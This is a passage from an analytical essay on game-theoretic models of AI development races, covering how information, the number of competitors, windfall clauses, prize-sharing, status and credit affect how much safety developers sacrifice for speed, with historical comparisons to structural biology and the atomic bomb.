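The middle row is an exception to the pattern, because public knowledge is safer there than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues say in the body of the paper that this can happen when enmity and µ are both low. By their formulas, with two developers and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer until µ reaches about 1.67. Even with full enmity, the two risks are equal when µ is at most 1. Total ignorance is never more dangerous than either kind of knowledge.

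They explain that when each developer knows only its own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak developer wins only if all the others are weak too. When everything is public, the winner takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. In the bottom row of the table, a developer that knows only its own capability is completely safe if that capability is at least 1.5, and both developers fall below 1.5 only 14% of the time. With public knowledge, the leader is completely safe if the gap is at least 0.5, and the gap is smaller than that 23% of the time. As µ grows, the chance that everyone is weak shrinks much faster than the chance that two developers are close.

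In the middle row, no developer can have a capability above 0.5, so all of them are weak. A developer that knows only its own capability is at most 33% safe, while a leader that knows it is 0.3 ahead is 60% safe.

Lower enmity also reduces risk much more when capabilities are public. If µ is 0.5 and enmity falls from 1 to 0.1, the risk under public knowledge drops from 83% to 19%, because a runner-up that hardly minds losing lets the leader be more careful. Under private knowledge the risk only drops from 83% to 70%. This is because weaker developers are less careful in this equilibrium, so any rival that a developer beats would have been a more dangerous winner. Even a developer that cares only about avoiding disaster wants to stay ahead of such rivals, and that limits how careful it can be.

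Armstrong and colleagues recommend more sharing when capability and enmity are low and more secrecy when either is higher, so the model does not support a general rule that AI developers should keep their progress secret. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need. Their advice is hard to apply because nobody has measured µ or e for a real race. Emery-Xu and colleagues have since found that the ranking of public and private knowledge also depends on how decisive the contest is.

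### More developers

With full enmity and a µ of 1.5, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 25% to 70% when developers know no one's capability, not even their own, from 50% to 75% when each knows only its own, and from 52% to 75% when all capabilities are public. When capabilities are all unknown or all public, an extra competitor always makes the race more dangerous, except where the risk is zero anyway.

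When each developer knows only its own capability, adding competitors has two opposite effects on safety. It makes every developer less careful. With an enmity of 0.5, for example, a developer needs a capability of 1.5 to be completely safe against one rival, but 3 against four rivals. But the winner is also likely to be more capable, because it is the best of five developers instead of two, and more capable developers take more care.

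At a µ of 2 the loss of care matters more, and going from two developers to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. At a µ of 5 the same change lowers the risk from 3% to a little over 1%. The winner is then about as likely to take some risk with five developers (8%) as with two (9%), but when the best of five falls short of the capability at which it would be completely safe, it is usually only slightly short. The two effects cancel at a µ of about 3.8.

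Armstrong and colleagues see little practical use in this exception and think encouraging groups to merge is the more useful policy. Splitting a developer in two would help only in very specific situations, and someone would have to make sure that neither half remembered the other's capabilities.

### How well the assumptions hold up

Under the score c − s, more care always means less speed. In online discussions of AI safety, people often object that safety work can also improve performance. Their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and more useful.

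The force of this objection depends on how much safety developers can add without slowing down. Suppose that the first half of the scale, from 0 to 0.5, takes away no speed. With two developers, full enmity, a µ of 1.5 and no information, nothing changes, because both already choose 0.75 and further safety work slows them as much as before. With public information, safety improves. The runner-up gains nothing by dropping below 0.5, so a leader with a gap of 0.2 can be 70% safe instead of 20%. The objection is a good one, but it removes the race only if developers can make disaster unlikely without losing speed.

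In their summary, *information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reject as unrealistic two other assumptions, that the developer with the higher score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. They note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, although the 2013 model predicts that developers who know they are close will cut corners. They explain this by the role of luck in research, which means that a small lead doesn't guarantee victory and so isn't worth much extra risk. In the race for the atomic bomb, for example, Soviet scientists had already found that graphite could slow neutrons, as Enrico Fermi did in America, but failed to use it in their programme. The laboratories' behaviour only weakly supports this explanation, since low enmity would also lead them to behave this way.

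Armstrong and colleagues defend the other assumption, that only the winner's precautions affect safety, in a footnote. They argue that a careless developer whose system causes a disaster first has, in effect, won the race. This covers the final system, but not dangerous tests before it or a loser that later builds its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count towards overall safety as well. Each developer then takes less care, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. At full enmity, with a µ of 1.5 and no information, giving both developers' precautions equal weight raises the risk from 25% to about 63%. When developers know their own capabilities and enmity is below 1, the weakest ones become more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but this doesn't offset the general decline in care.

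The 2013 model also covers disasters that are much worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* presents itself as departing from that model by letting a disaster do more harm than a win does good. Its payoffs are 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a disaster, where C can be greater than 1. Adding C to all three payoffs and then dividing them by 1 + C doesn't change any developer's choices, and the payoffs become 1, 1 − W/(1 + C) and 0. These are the original payoffs with enmity e equal to W/(1 + C), so a worse disaster is equivalent to lower enmity. The 2013 model leaves out only enmity above 1, where developers would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

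This makes the most alarming numbers, which assume an enmity of 1, look less relevant to AGI. If the winner takes all, but a disaster is nine times as bad as a win is good, enmity is only 0.1. With two developers, a µ of 1.5 and public information, the risk then falls from 52% to about 7%. The post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* makes a similar point. A developer may think an enemy's victory would serve its values better than an accident on either side, and so may decide that cutting corners isn't worth it. However, the model assumes that every developer knows exactly how likely its own system is to cause a disaster. A developer that underestimates the danger, or doesn't believe in it, could still cut corners even if it would much rather lose than cause a disaster.

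Armstrong and colleagues also give every developer the same enmity, though they mention different levels as a possible refinement. If levels differed in the public case, the e in gap/e would be the runner-up's enmity, because the formula comes from comparing the runner-up's two options. The leader's own enmity would have no effect, so its goodwill alone couldn't make the race safe. With a gap of 0.2, a leader would be 20% safe against a runner-up with full enmity and 50% safe against one with an enmity of 0.4. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a related result by letting states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suppose that democracies mind more than autocracies, and find that a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy. Their evidence for that supposition comes from how democracies treat casualties in war, which may not carry over to technology.

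Finally, each developer chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues imagine that real developers might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others, but the model includes only the equilibrium itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* contrasts such one-time decisions with its own model, in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress. With only one move, a developer can't slow down when its system begins to look dangerous, which Anthropic did in November when it delayed the training of its next model. It also can't reward a rival for slowing down.

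Adding time to the model need not overturn all its results. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. In their model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. This is close to the public case of the 2013 model, where a runner-up that has low enmity or is far behind has no reason to cut corners to overtake the leader.

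## Sharing the prize

If developers hurry because winning pays much more than losing, dividing the winnings is one remedy. How much this helps depends on what determines the shares. Developers can fix the shares before the race, for instance by contract, whereas ordinary competition for customers gives a larger share to whoever moves faster.

In the example with a prize of 100, the chance of disaster stays at 16% when one developer is Fast and 20% when both are. A Fast developer still counts as four units of effort and a Careful developer as one.

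| How the developers divide the 100 | Both Careful | One Fast, one Careful | Both Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 50 each | 64 and 20 | 40 each |
| In proportion to speed | 50 each | 67.2 and 16.8 | 40 each |
| Equal halves, fixed in advance | 50 each | 42 each | 40 each |

With fixed halves, speed changes only the risk. Going Fast lowers a developer's payoff from 50 to 42 against a Careful rival and from 42 to 40 against a Fast one, so Careful is always its best reply. With proportional shares, going Fast raises its payoff by 17.2 or 23.2, slightly more than the 14 or 20 it gains when the winner takes all. The gain is larger because the Fast developer now takes 80% of the prize in races that the Careful one would have won.

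Proportional shares do help when a tiny lead would otherwise decide the race, but they never stop paying for speed.

### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a promise, made before anyone has won the race, to give away a large part of any extreme profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly for fairness. Bova and colleagues added it to the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to see whether it would also make the race safer.

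Two numbers describe a clause for sharing the prize. The pledge, τ (tau), is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, written d here, measures how much a developer dislikes the money going to the chosen causes, from 0, where this is as good as winning and keeping it, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. If d is 0.4, giving the whole prize away is worth 60% as much to the developer as keeping it.

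1. A safe winner keeps 1 − τ and gives away τ, which is worth τ(1 − d) to it. Its payoff is 1 − τd.
2. A loser values what the winner keeps at (1 − τ)(1 − e) and the donation at τ(1 − d).
3. The donation is worth the same to both, so the difference between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e.
4. Dividing that difference by the winner's payoff gives the new enmity, **e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)**.

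The original model then applies unchanged, with this lower enmity. When developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With two developers and a µ of 1, the risk is 50% at an enmity of 1, 33% at 0.75 and zero at 0.5. The next table gives the risk for different pledges when enmity starts at 1.

| Donation enmity | No pledge | Pledge of 25% | Pledge of 50% | Pledge of 75% |
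|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 47% | 40% | 20% |

Who receives the money therefore matters as much as how much the winner gives. At a donation enmity of 1, even a pledge of 99% would change nothing, because it would shrink the value of winning and the gap between winning and losing by the same proportion. The best recipients are causes that all the developers already care about. Paying the loser directly would take a smaller pledge. If the winner hands over a third of the prize, the loser ends up with half as much as the winner, enmity falls to 0.5 and the risk disappears.

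In the version that Bova and colleagues study, the clause takes effect only if every developer signs, so a developer deciding whether to sign compares a race in which all have pledged with one in which nobody has. At a donation enmity of 0.4, the average payoff in this example rises from 0.25 without a clause to 0.44 with a pledge of 50% and 0.575 with a pledge of 75%. Developers gain from the pledge because the prize is more likely to survive, and because half the time the money given away would otherwise have gone to a rival. At a donation enmity of 0.8, no pledge in the table is worth signing.

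Bova and colleagues mostly examine a milder race, with two developers, an enmity of 0.5, a µ of 2, and capabilities that become public after signing. In this race, developers would pledge the entire prize if their donation enmity were no more than about 0.4. The limit is one minus the payoff they expect without a clause, so it rises as the race gets worse. With five developers it is about 0.67 by the same formula. A developer at that limit would sign even though it would rather see a rival win than see the money go to those causes, because signing also makes the race safe. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous in order to win signatures, because the negotiations might fail.

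### Whether the winner would pay

A developer might sign a clause while the race is open and regret signing once it is ahead. Bova and colleagues think this would be rare. They find that developers who already know each other's capabilities can often agree on a clause more easily than developers who don't. Suppose a leader with full enmity has a lead that lets it be only 30% safe. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of about 80% lets the leader be completely safe and raises its payoff from 0.30 to 0.68.

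That works for a leader with a small lead, but one with a large lead would be safe anyway, so the pledge only costs it money. In the milder race, with the whole prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader gets 0.6 under the clause, so it would rather have no clause whenever its lead would let it be more than 60% safe. By the model's formulas, this happens in 72% of races. Bova and colleagues concede that the leader would want a weaker clause but say it would still prefer the original to none. That is true only when the race is close. A leader that is far ahead would want out of the clause, so a clause signed early has to be legally hard to leave.

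A developer that has already won is even harder to bind. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Doubt about payment weakens a clause even if the winner would pay, because the promise has to change behaviour during the race. If every developer thinks there is an even chance that the winner will pay, a pledge of 50% has the same effect as a pledge of 25%. This raises the risk in the top row of the table from zero to 33%.

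OpenAI's history suggests that such promises can also be abandoned long before anyone wins. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026), the company promised Microsoft a portion of its future profits, capped at 100 times Microsoft's initial investment. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company moved to a structure without profit caps. It reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure in October 2025. OpenAI legally gave up a limit on what its investors could gain from winning the race because it needed money to stay in it.

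The restructuring also gave the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation a share fixed in advance. The foundation holds 26% of the new company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* (2026). In the model, such a stake makes rivals less anxious to beat OpenAI only if they value what the foundation would do with the money.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made another kind of promise in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

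In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions only because the runner-up might overtake it. If the runner-up has credibly promised to stop, the leader can be completely safe however small its lead. The Charter also says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve it, which amounts to claiming that OpenAI's enmity towards a safe rival is close to zero.

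The promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safe and well-intentioned enough to qualify. The trigger also suits a race with one clear leader. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, several could have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and each could reasonably expect the others to stop.

It is unclear whether the pledge still stands. It was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had set out a new list in April that omits the pledge. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Under the new principles, OpenAI instead expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The principles don't describe what would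 trigger such a period, or require OpenAI to stop competing. In November, OpenAI wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The company may never have formally withdrawn the pledge, but a rival that slowed down because it counted on OpenAI to stop would be taking a considerable risk.

### A share of the market in every round

AI companies earn money during the race by selling products, and a faster company usually sells more. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with both this income and a prize at the end. In each of many rounds, two developers divide a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A Safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a safety cost c each round, while an Unsafe one moves at speed s > 1 and pays no safety cost.

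In the version without inspections, a developer receives these payoffs in each round, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Later experiments with people used the same matrix.

| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is Safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Developer is Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

A developer earns 1.4 more by choosing Unsafe than Safe, whatever its rival does. Of this, 1 is the saved cost of safety and 0.4 comes from the larger market share that speed brings. If the developers agreed to split the market evenly regardless of speed, the advantage would fall to the saved cost of 1. This matrix alone isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because two Unsafe developers get 2 each and two Safe developers get only 1 each.

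A developer that always chooses Unsafe has a probability p of losing everything it has earned in a setback, and one that chooses Unsafe half the time runs half that risk. The first developer to complete W rounds of work wins a final prize, B, which two developers split if they finish together. An Unsafe developer works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. With a B of 10,000 and a W of 100, two Safe developers each average 50 per round from the final prize and 1 from the market. An Unsafe developer facing a Safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 150 per round. The average payoffs per round at a risk of 60% are as follows.

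| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is Unsafe** | 61 | 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the final prize accounts for nearly all of it.

Han and colleagues model a population of, say, 100 developers who race in pairs and sometimes copy one another instead of calculating best replies. A developer compares its average payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × difference)), where β is the strength of imitation. With β at 0.1, it copies a developer that earns the same as it does half the time, and one that earns 10 more 73% of the time. Occasionally a developer switches to a random strategy. If these random switches are rare, the population is nearly always all Safe or all Unsafe, and it spends most of its time in whichever state is harder to disrupt. In a large population,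 that is the state in which everyone plays the strategy that does better against a rival equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe. At a risk of 60%, Unsafe averages 45.9 against such a rival and Safe averages 25.8, so Unsafe spreads.

When the final prize is large and the race is short, Unsafe play spreads if the risk is below 1 − 1/(3s), and a population of Unsafe developers earns less than a population of Safe ones if the risk is above 1 − 1/s. With s at 1.5, this gives three zones. Below a risk of about 0.33, Unsafe play spreads and developers earn more than they would if all played Safe. Between about 0.33 and 0.78, Unsafe play still spreads, but developers earn less than they would if all played Safe. Above about 0.78, Unsafe play does not spread.

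- If the risk is below 33%, Unsafe play spreads and the developers are better off for it, because finishing 50% faster more than makes up for the setbacks.
- If the risk is between 33% and 78%, Unsafe play spreads although everyone would earn more if all were Safe.
- If the risk is above 78%, Safe play spreads and developers earn more from it.

Han and colleagues argue that regulation is useful only in the middle zone. But they measure social welfare by the developers' own average payoff. If a setback also harmed the public, unsafe play would become socially harmful at a risk below 33%.

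The middle zone widens with more competitors. With five developers it runs from 33% to 94%, because one Unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the Safe ones of the final prize. If a setback also wipes out a Safe rival's earnings, the thresholds in a short race stay the same, because a Safe developer facing an Unsafe one has almost nothing to lose.

The model can also be used to compare ways of dividing the final prize. Suppose the prize is lost if an Unsafe developer suffers a setback, and the market income is too small to matter. The same comparison for two developers then gives these thresholds.

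| Who gets the final prize | Unsafe play spreads if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| The faster developer | 78% |
| Both, in proportion to speed (60% and 40%) | 52% |
| Both, in equal halves | 33% |

Proportional division helps here, unlike in the example with a prize of 100, because the alternative is a race that the faster developer is certain to win. It still leaves a harmful zone between 33% and 52%. Splitting the prize equally removes that zone, so Unsafe play spreads only when it makes the developers better off.

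When the race is very long, the final prize hardly matters and developers' payoffs depend mainly on market income. For some combinations of risk and inspection, Han and colleagues then find the opposite problem: Safe play spreads although developers would earn more by taking risks. Without inspections, and with the same b, c and s, this happens when the risk is between 25% and 50%. Safe play survives there because some developers start Safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In the payoff formulas, though, these developers never suffer a setback, even when they copy an Unsafe rival for almost the whole race. If they ran the same risk as the rival, Safe play would spread only above 50%, where it also earns developers more, so the problem would disappear. This weakens the case for encouraging risk in long races.

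### Penalties and rewards

Developers in this model earn more when they move faster, so they can influence each other by changing each other's speed. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020; published in *PLOS ONE* in 2021) adds Safe developers who give up some of their own speed to do this. Some slow down Unsafe rivals, for instance by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. Others speed up Safe rivals by sharing knowledge or staff.

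Penalties reduce unsafe play in the harmful zone even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. If the penalty is strong enough to stop both developers, the punishing strategy does better than Unsafe play throughout that zone, because the offender can no longer finish and collect the final prize. Weaker penalties work in only part of the zone. When risks are low, however, penalties that slow the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also suppress unsafe play that would have raised the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

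Rewards don't have this drawback, but they are harder to sustain. If a reward adds 1 to a Safe rival's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, rewarding does better than Unsafe play once the risk is above 67%, compared with 78% for playing Safe without giving rewards. But developers who play Safe without giving rewards can still receive them, so they do better than the givers. The givers die out, Unsafe play returns, and the cycle starts again. In the harmful zone, penalties do at least as well as rewards unless the rewards are very effective and also slow the giver a lot, such as giving up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a rival's.

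Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and that penalties work better when the risk is known to be high. The advice about rewards depends on counting only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster would also harm other people, suppressing a gamble that is profitable for developers may not be a mistake.

### Several prizes

A prize can also be shared by rank, with something for second place and perhaps third. Economists who study contests usually want contestants to try harder, so anyone who wants a slower race has to read their results in reverse. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, consider contestants who know their own ability but not their rivals'. They find that an organiser with a fixed sum of money gets the most total effort by putting it all into first prize if each extra unit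 of effort is no harder than the last. If each extra unit is harder, several prizes may draw more effort. A second prize gives weaker contestants something within reach, but it also makes losing less painful for the strongest.

Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) show in *Turning Up the Heat* that making the prizes above last place more unequal reduces average effort when contestants are equally able, each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, and whoever comes last gets nothing. For example, suppose three contestants compete for prizes that total 1, the cost of effort is its square, and whoever puts in the most effort wins. In equilibrium, each contestant chooses its effort at random, because a rival could narrowly beat a predictable choice.

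| Prizes | Average effort | Average effort of the front-runner |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 |

If three contestants share the prize equally, they have nothing to compete for. Splitting it between only the top two makes them work harder on average than a single prize does, because nobody wants to be the one who gets nothing. It also slows down the front-runner. Which effect matters more for AI depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the leader or from the whole field. Like Lazear and Rosen's workers, these contestants can't cause a disaster, so the result is better evidence about spending than about carelessness.

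With three or more developers, an agreement that rewards second place but not third could intensify competition among those behind the leader. This can't happen with two developers, because the second prize goes to the only loser. A windfall clause avoids the problem if the causes it funds matter equally to all the developers, since the donation is then worth as much to the developer in last place as to the one in second.

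## Prizes other than money

A windfall clause works best when developers care about the causes it would fund, so it relies on motives other than profit. Race models can include any such motive because their payoffs are utilities, which are numbers that reflect how a developer ranks outcomes and how much risk it would take to get the ones it prefers.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows how to find such a number without putting a price on anything. He sets the payoff from a disaster at −1, from surviving but losing at 0, and from winning at a variable π. A developer's expected payoff is π times its chance of winning, minus the chance of disaster. If π is 0.05, the developer would accept at most one extra percentage point of disaster risk for every 20 percentage points added to its chance of winning. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this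 corresponds to an enmity of π/(1 + π), or about 0.048.

Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 Compton learned that a nuclear explosion might set off the hydrogen in the oceans. He recalled thinking that Nazi slavery would be better than any chance of ending mankind, which implies a π of zero. Later he was willing to proceed if the risk was below about three in a million. If the bomb made the difference between certain defeat and certain victory, that limit implies a π of 0.000003. If it raised the chance of victory by only ten percentage points, π was ten times larger. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely and suggests that 1% would have been a more realistic estimate.

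### Five questions about a prize

Two prizes can produce the same payoffs and still call for different remedies. Five questions help to sort them.

- **Can developers divide it?** If so, an agreement can raise the loser's share, as it can with money.
- **Can something else compensate the loser?** A company that misses out on fame may accept cash, but a government that fears conquest may not.
- **Does one side's gain equal the other's loss?** If so, making everyone richer doesn't help the loser, as with the positional goods described earlier.
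- **Does more stop mattering?** A developer that only needs enough of something has no reason to race once it has enough.
- **Does the prize survive a disaster?** If the winner keeps part of it, disaster is less of a deterrent.

A developer has more reason to go fast if part of the prize survives a disaster. In the example with a prize of 100, a disaster leaves both developers with nothing. If the winner instead kept 50, perhaps because its fame outlasted the accident, a Fast developer facing a Careful one would get 72 instead of 64, and the gain from abandoning a careful race would rise from 14 to 22.

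The table gives rough answers for five prizes.

| Prize | Divisible? | Can the loser be compensated? | One side's gain is the other's loss? | Does more stop mattering? | Survives a disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for being first | Partly | Partly | Largely, for a single discovery | Not clearly | It can survive an accident |
| Status | No | With money, at a price | Yes | Only at the top | Only if people remain to confer it |
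| Security | Both sides can have it | Rarely with money | Only if the technology favours attack | Yes, once attack is deterred | Not a shared disaster |
| Control over values | Often | With influence over other issues | Only where values conflict | Depends on the aim | Not if control is lost |
| Safe handling | Everyone shares it | Not with money | No | Yes, once the risk is negligible | No |

### Credit for being first

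Scientists race for credit, and structural biologists leave unusually good records of their races. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by passing X-rays through protein crystals and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Before publishing, they upload the result to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps it hidden, usually for two to six months.

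Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, count a race whenever a second team uploads the same or a very similar protein before the first team's release, so that both teams have finished their work without seeing the other's result. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of projects.

Scientists who lost a race to publish still got much of the credit. The losing paper was 2.6% less likely to appear in print and received 21% fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. If citations were the whole payoff, the loser would receive 79% as much as the winner. But credit also depends on reputation. When a prominent laboratory beat an obscure one, it got 65% of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a prominent one got only 46%.

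Scientists expect a much harsher race than the evidence suggests. The 822 structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey predicted that a losing paper would get 59% fewer citations, which implies a loser's share of 41%. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, while the archive suggests 3%. Since people act on what they expect, better information might make them less anxious to hurry. Some journals have introduced a grace period in which they will consider papers that a rival has beaten to publication, which raises the loser's share of the credit.

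Hill and Stein's companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), examines whether competition makes scientists less careful. In their model, two scientists each decide how long to work on a project. More time improves the result but raises the risk that the other publishes first. Both finish sooner when second place brings a smaller reward, or when a rival is more likely to be working on the same problem. Promising projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

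To test this, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's promise from what was known beforehand, such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They measured speed as the time between X-raying the crystal and uploading the result, which leaves out the time spent growing the crystal. For quality, they combined three technical measures that the archive itself calculates or checks, including how much detail the X-ray data reveal.

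Proteins at the 90th percentile of promise had about a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with 6% for those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the structures of the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how much quality typically varies between structures).

Important proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for their size reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth, but size may not capture all of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, whose publicly funded researchers aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These researchers spent slightly longer on the more promising proteins. The quality of their structures also fell as promise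 rose, but less steeply than in ordinary laboratories. Subtracting their pattern from that of ordinary laboratories gives a more cautious estimate of competition's effect.

| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| More and less promising proteins in ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
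| Survey of 309 structural biologists: rival very likely or very unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | Score for planned checks 3.4% lower |

The survey randomly told some respondents that a rival was probably working on the same project and others that one probably wasn't. Random assignment deals with the worry about difficult proteins, although respondents may not do what they say they would. Hill and Stein found broadly similar responses in other fields, from ecology to optics.

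Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

AI development resembles structural biology in some ways. Hill and Stein expect their result to hold where researchers agree on which projects are valuable, where losing carries a real penalty, and where quality comes more from steady work than from lucky breakthroughs. AI companies largely agree on what is worth building, and testing a model takes steady work, though making a superintelligence safe may require a breakthrough. But AI companies can study each other's releases, whereas structural biologists can't see how far their rivals have got. A poor protein structure also mostly wastes other people's time and money, and another team can redo it. The risk of a disaster that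 would kill the developer gives it a much stronger reason to be careful, and such a disaster might leave nobody to repair the damage. The studies are therefore good evidence that people cut corners for credit, but they don't show how much an AI company would do so.

### Status

Status in its purest form can't grow for everyone at once, unlike credit, which can grow when a discovery turns out to matter more than people thought. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, define a contestant's status as the number of contestants ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, so the payoffs always add up to zero. If four developers each have their own rank, their payoffs are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If the top two share a rank and so do the bottom two, the payoffs are 2, 2, −2 and −2.

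In the model, contestants know their own ability but not their rivals', and greater ability makes effort cheaper. An organiser decides how many ranks there are and how many people share each one. To find the total effort, take each boundary between neighbouring ranks and multiply three numbers:

number of people in those two ranks × number of people above the boundary × expected ability of the strongest person below it.

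Each total is the sum of the results for all the boundaries. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected abilities of four contestants are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives these totals.

| Ranking | Status payoffs | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one rank | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One winner and three others | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 2.4 |
| Top two and bottom two | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 3.2 |
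| Four separate ranks | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 4.0 |

Moldovanu and colleagues prove that, in a contest for status, an organiser who wants as much effort as possible always puts one person alone at the top. If abilities are evenly spread, everyone else should have a separate rank too. If outstanding ability is rare enough, everyone below the winner should share one rank. The effort may benefit the organiser, but it doesn't increase the contestants' total status, so on average they would be better off if nobody tried.

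Someone who wants AI companies to race less would prefer a safety standard that all of them can meet to a public league table, which gives every company a rank to defend. But a title that every company holds wouldn't satisfy those that want to stand out, because the status a reward conveys depends on its scarcity, as Besley points out in *Status Incentives*.

Money can compensate for low status if contestants are willing to trade one for the other. Moldovanu and colleagues also study a version in which status comes entirely from winning more money than others. With four contestants and a budget of 10, the organiser gets the most effort by paying the winner 7 and the others 1 each. The payment of 1 offsets a loser's status of −1, which is just enough to keep the loser in the contest. Paying everyone 2.5 would leave contestants no reason to compete, because they would all have the same money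 and status.

This model does not include disasters, but one can be added. With two developers, winning is worth 1 in status and losing is worth −1. If a disaster that kills everyone is worth 0, a developer that cares only about status would prefer it to losing. Its enmity is 2, which is beyond the range that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman considered. Real developers presumably also value survival. If surviving is worth 9 units on top of any status, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 8, so enmity falls to 0.2. A desire for status is therefore most dangerous in people who think they have little else to lose.

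### Security and the German bomb

Unlike status, security is something both sides can have. If two states can each deter an attack, better weapons may make neither much safer. But a technology that lets its owner disarm the other side makes losing much worse, and money can't easily compensate the loser. A state's incentive to race therefore depends on whether it believes a rival's success would threaten it, and not just on whether it wants security.

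That belief can keep a race going after the rival has dropped out. The Allies feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but the Germans had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build one would probably fail, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built a large industrial programme. According to Polborn, Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that Hitler disliked the possibility of an uncontrolled chain reaction. If so, fear of disaster helped restrain Germany, but the Allies couldn't see that restraint and respond to it.

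Allied intelligence was fragmentary, and Preston (2017) argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove the effort to build a bomb first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, sent the Alsos Mission to find out what the Germans had achieved. Two Italian physicists told the mission that a German bomb would have taken at least a decade, but the Nuclear Museum notes that it found nothing conclusive in Italy. The mission found the decisive documents in Strasbourg in November 1944, and Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic weapons. That was eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

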